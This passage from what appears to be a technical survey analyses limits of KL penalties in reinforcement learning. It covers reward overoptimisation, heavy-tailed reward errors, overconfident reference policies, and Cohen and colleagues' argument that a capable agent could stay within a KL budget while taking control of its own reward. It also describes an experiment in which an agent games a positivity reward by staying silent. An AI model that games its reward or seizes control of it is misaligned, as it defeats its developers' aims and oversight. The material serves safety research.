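Allowing more KL divergence from the reference model brings no further gain once the allowed divergence exceeds roughly log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Beyond that point, it also risks fitting the reward model's errors. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Even someone who knew the exact quality of those responses could only pick the best of them, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is on average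 at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

In one set of experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true scores, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest achievable gain in true score closely followed √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, although log M fitted almost as well. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

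Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n selection or reweighted 8,192 samples per prompt by the formula for the tilted distribution, without training a policy. The same pattern appeared with the tilted distribution, so the limit comes from the target distribution, and a better training algorithm would not remove it. Distributional control has the same weakness if its features are graded scores from a flawed classifier.

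### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty gives even less protection if the reward occasionally overrates an output by a huge amount. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors with a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential of t. They construct a bad model in three steps:

1. Choose a very high reward t that the reference model almost never earns.
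2. Raise the total probability of outputs with rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c, keeping their relative proportions.
3. Scale down all other outputs equally to make room.

The average reward rises by about c or more, because a fraction c/t of the outputs have a reward of at least t. With c fixed, the KL divergence from the reference model shrinks to zero as t grows. Suppose rewards above t have probability 1/t³ under the reference model. A reward above 10,000 then has a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand increases the average reward by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. Raising the probability of a reward above a million to one in a thousand increases the average by about 1,000 or more, with a KL divergence of 0.03 nats.

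If the probability were exp(−t) instead, the first of these changes would require 10 nats. With a heavy tail, a model can therefore get a very large reward with almost no increase in KL divergence, while 99.9% of its outputs keep their old proportions. If these rewards come from errors, true quality barely improves. The theorem proves that such models exist, but whether training produces one depends on the algorithm.

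The tilted distribution is also undefined in this case, because its normalising constant Z, the sum of a(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, is infinite when the reward has a heavy upper tail. Dymetman rules this out by assuming that the reward has an upper limit. Pass-or-fail detectors satisfy this assumption, so distributional control with yes-or-no features and ordinary verifiers both avoid this failure.

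Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. In practice the errors are probably not independent, which Kwa and colleagues think explains the decline that Gao and colleagues found.

Tests on two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. The tests also included a search for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the highest-scoring sequence it found 1% of the time would require about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible outputs, so it could have missed larger errors.

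### What closeness to the reference model preserves

Staying close to the reference model preserves its faults as well as its fluency. If 5% of the reference model's biographies that pass the detector mention an award the model invented, 5% of the biographies drawn from the filtered distribution will too. A developer who knows about a bias can correct it with a distributional constraint, but that requires another detector.

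Gaps in the reference model are harder to repair. If the model almost never shows a behaviour, requiring that behaviour means a large KL divergence from the model, and the developer may not find a single example by sampling.

The filtered distribution still provides some protection, because it multiplies the probability of any output by at most 1/A, where A is now the share of reference outputs that the detector accepts. Suppose the reference model does something disastrous once in a million outputs, and the detector accepts 10% of all outputs. The rate after filtering is at most one in 100,000, even if the detector accepts every disaster. The filtered distribution's KL divergence from the reference model is 2.3 nats, but other distributions with the same divergence could produce disasters about 20% of the time, because KL divergence is an average and does not limit each output's probability.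 The protection depends on sampling accurately from the filtered distribution, and it weakens as A gets smaller.

### Small KL divergence, bad behaviour

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL limit may fail to restrain a capable agent when the reference model only imitates trusted people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but an imitator gives it a 1% probability because it has too little data to rule it out. The imitator is still close to the people, with KL(people‖imitator) ≈ 0.01. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, even though KL(agent‖people) is infinite.

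Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. This method considers every computable explanation of the data and gives an explanation whose program is n bits long an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward, and an event that has not yet happened.
2. For each explanation of how people behave, construct a second one that makes identical predictions until the event, then switches to that policy.
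3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which is small if the event and the reward are simple to describe.
4. Past data cannot distinguish the two, so the second explanation keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
5. Once the event happens, an agent can follow the reward-seeking policy for a total KL divergence of about Δ bits, however long it continues.

If Δ were 20, the total would be 13.9 nats. This matters when near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, as it might if an agent could take control of its own reward. More training data helps very little, because simple events keep happening for the first time.

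Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's replies, and the reward was how positive those replies sounded. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. It learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing too, which scored a neutral 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few replies, and continued silence added little after that. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

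A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the reference model does once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that real teachers stay silent even that often. A minimum reply length would have prevented this particular failure, but someone would have had to anticipate it.

The theorem is a weaker guide to current systems. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic and that their experiment did not test whether policies with near-maximal reward are simple to describe. Nobody knows how large Δ would be for a real language model, so developers can't use the theorem to work out which budgets are safe.

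The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation of the trusted people's behaviour assigns to it, and uses the leftover probability to request help from a person. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people would, so an agent within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the people. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator, and the agent would sometimes have to stop and request help.

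### An overconfident reference model

A reference model can also be too certain in unfamiliar situations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots whose reference policy was a neural network trained on expert demonstrations. For each situation, the network produced a bell curve over possible movements. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the curve became extremely narrow, although the network had no evidence about what to do there.

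If the trained policy's average movement differs from the reference's by δ, and the reference has variance σ², the KL divergence contains the term δ²/(2σ²). A difference of 0.1 contributes 0.5 nats when the variance is 0.01, but 5 nats when it is 0.001. The penalty therefore pulls the robot strongly towards the reference's guesses where they are least reliable. As the variance shrinks, the gradients also grow large enough to make training unstable.

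Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain away from its data. On a task where a robot hand had to open a door, they gave several reference policies the same average movements and changed only the variances. The trained robots succeeded almost every time with variances from the Gaussian process, but at most 20% of the time with variances from neural networks. Setting a minimum variance did not fix this, because the reference also has to be less certain in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones.
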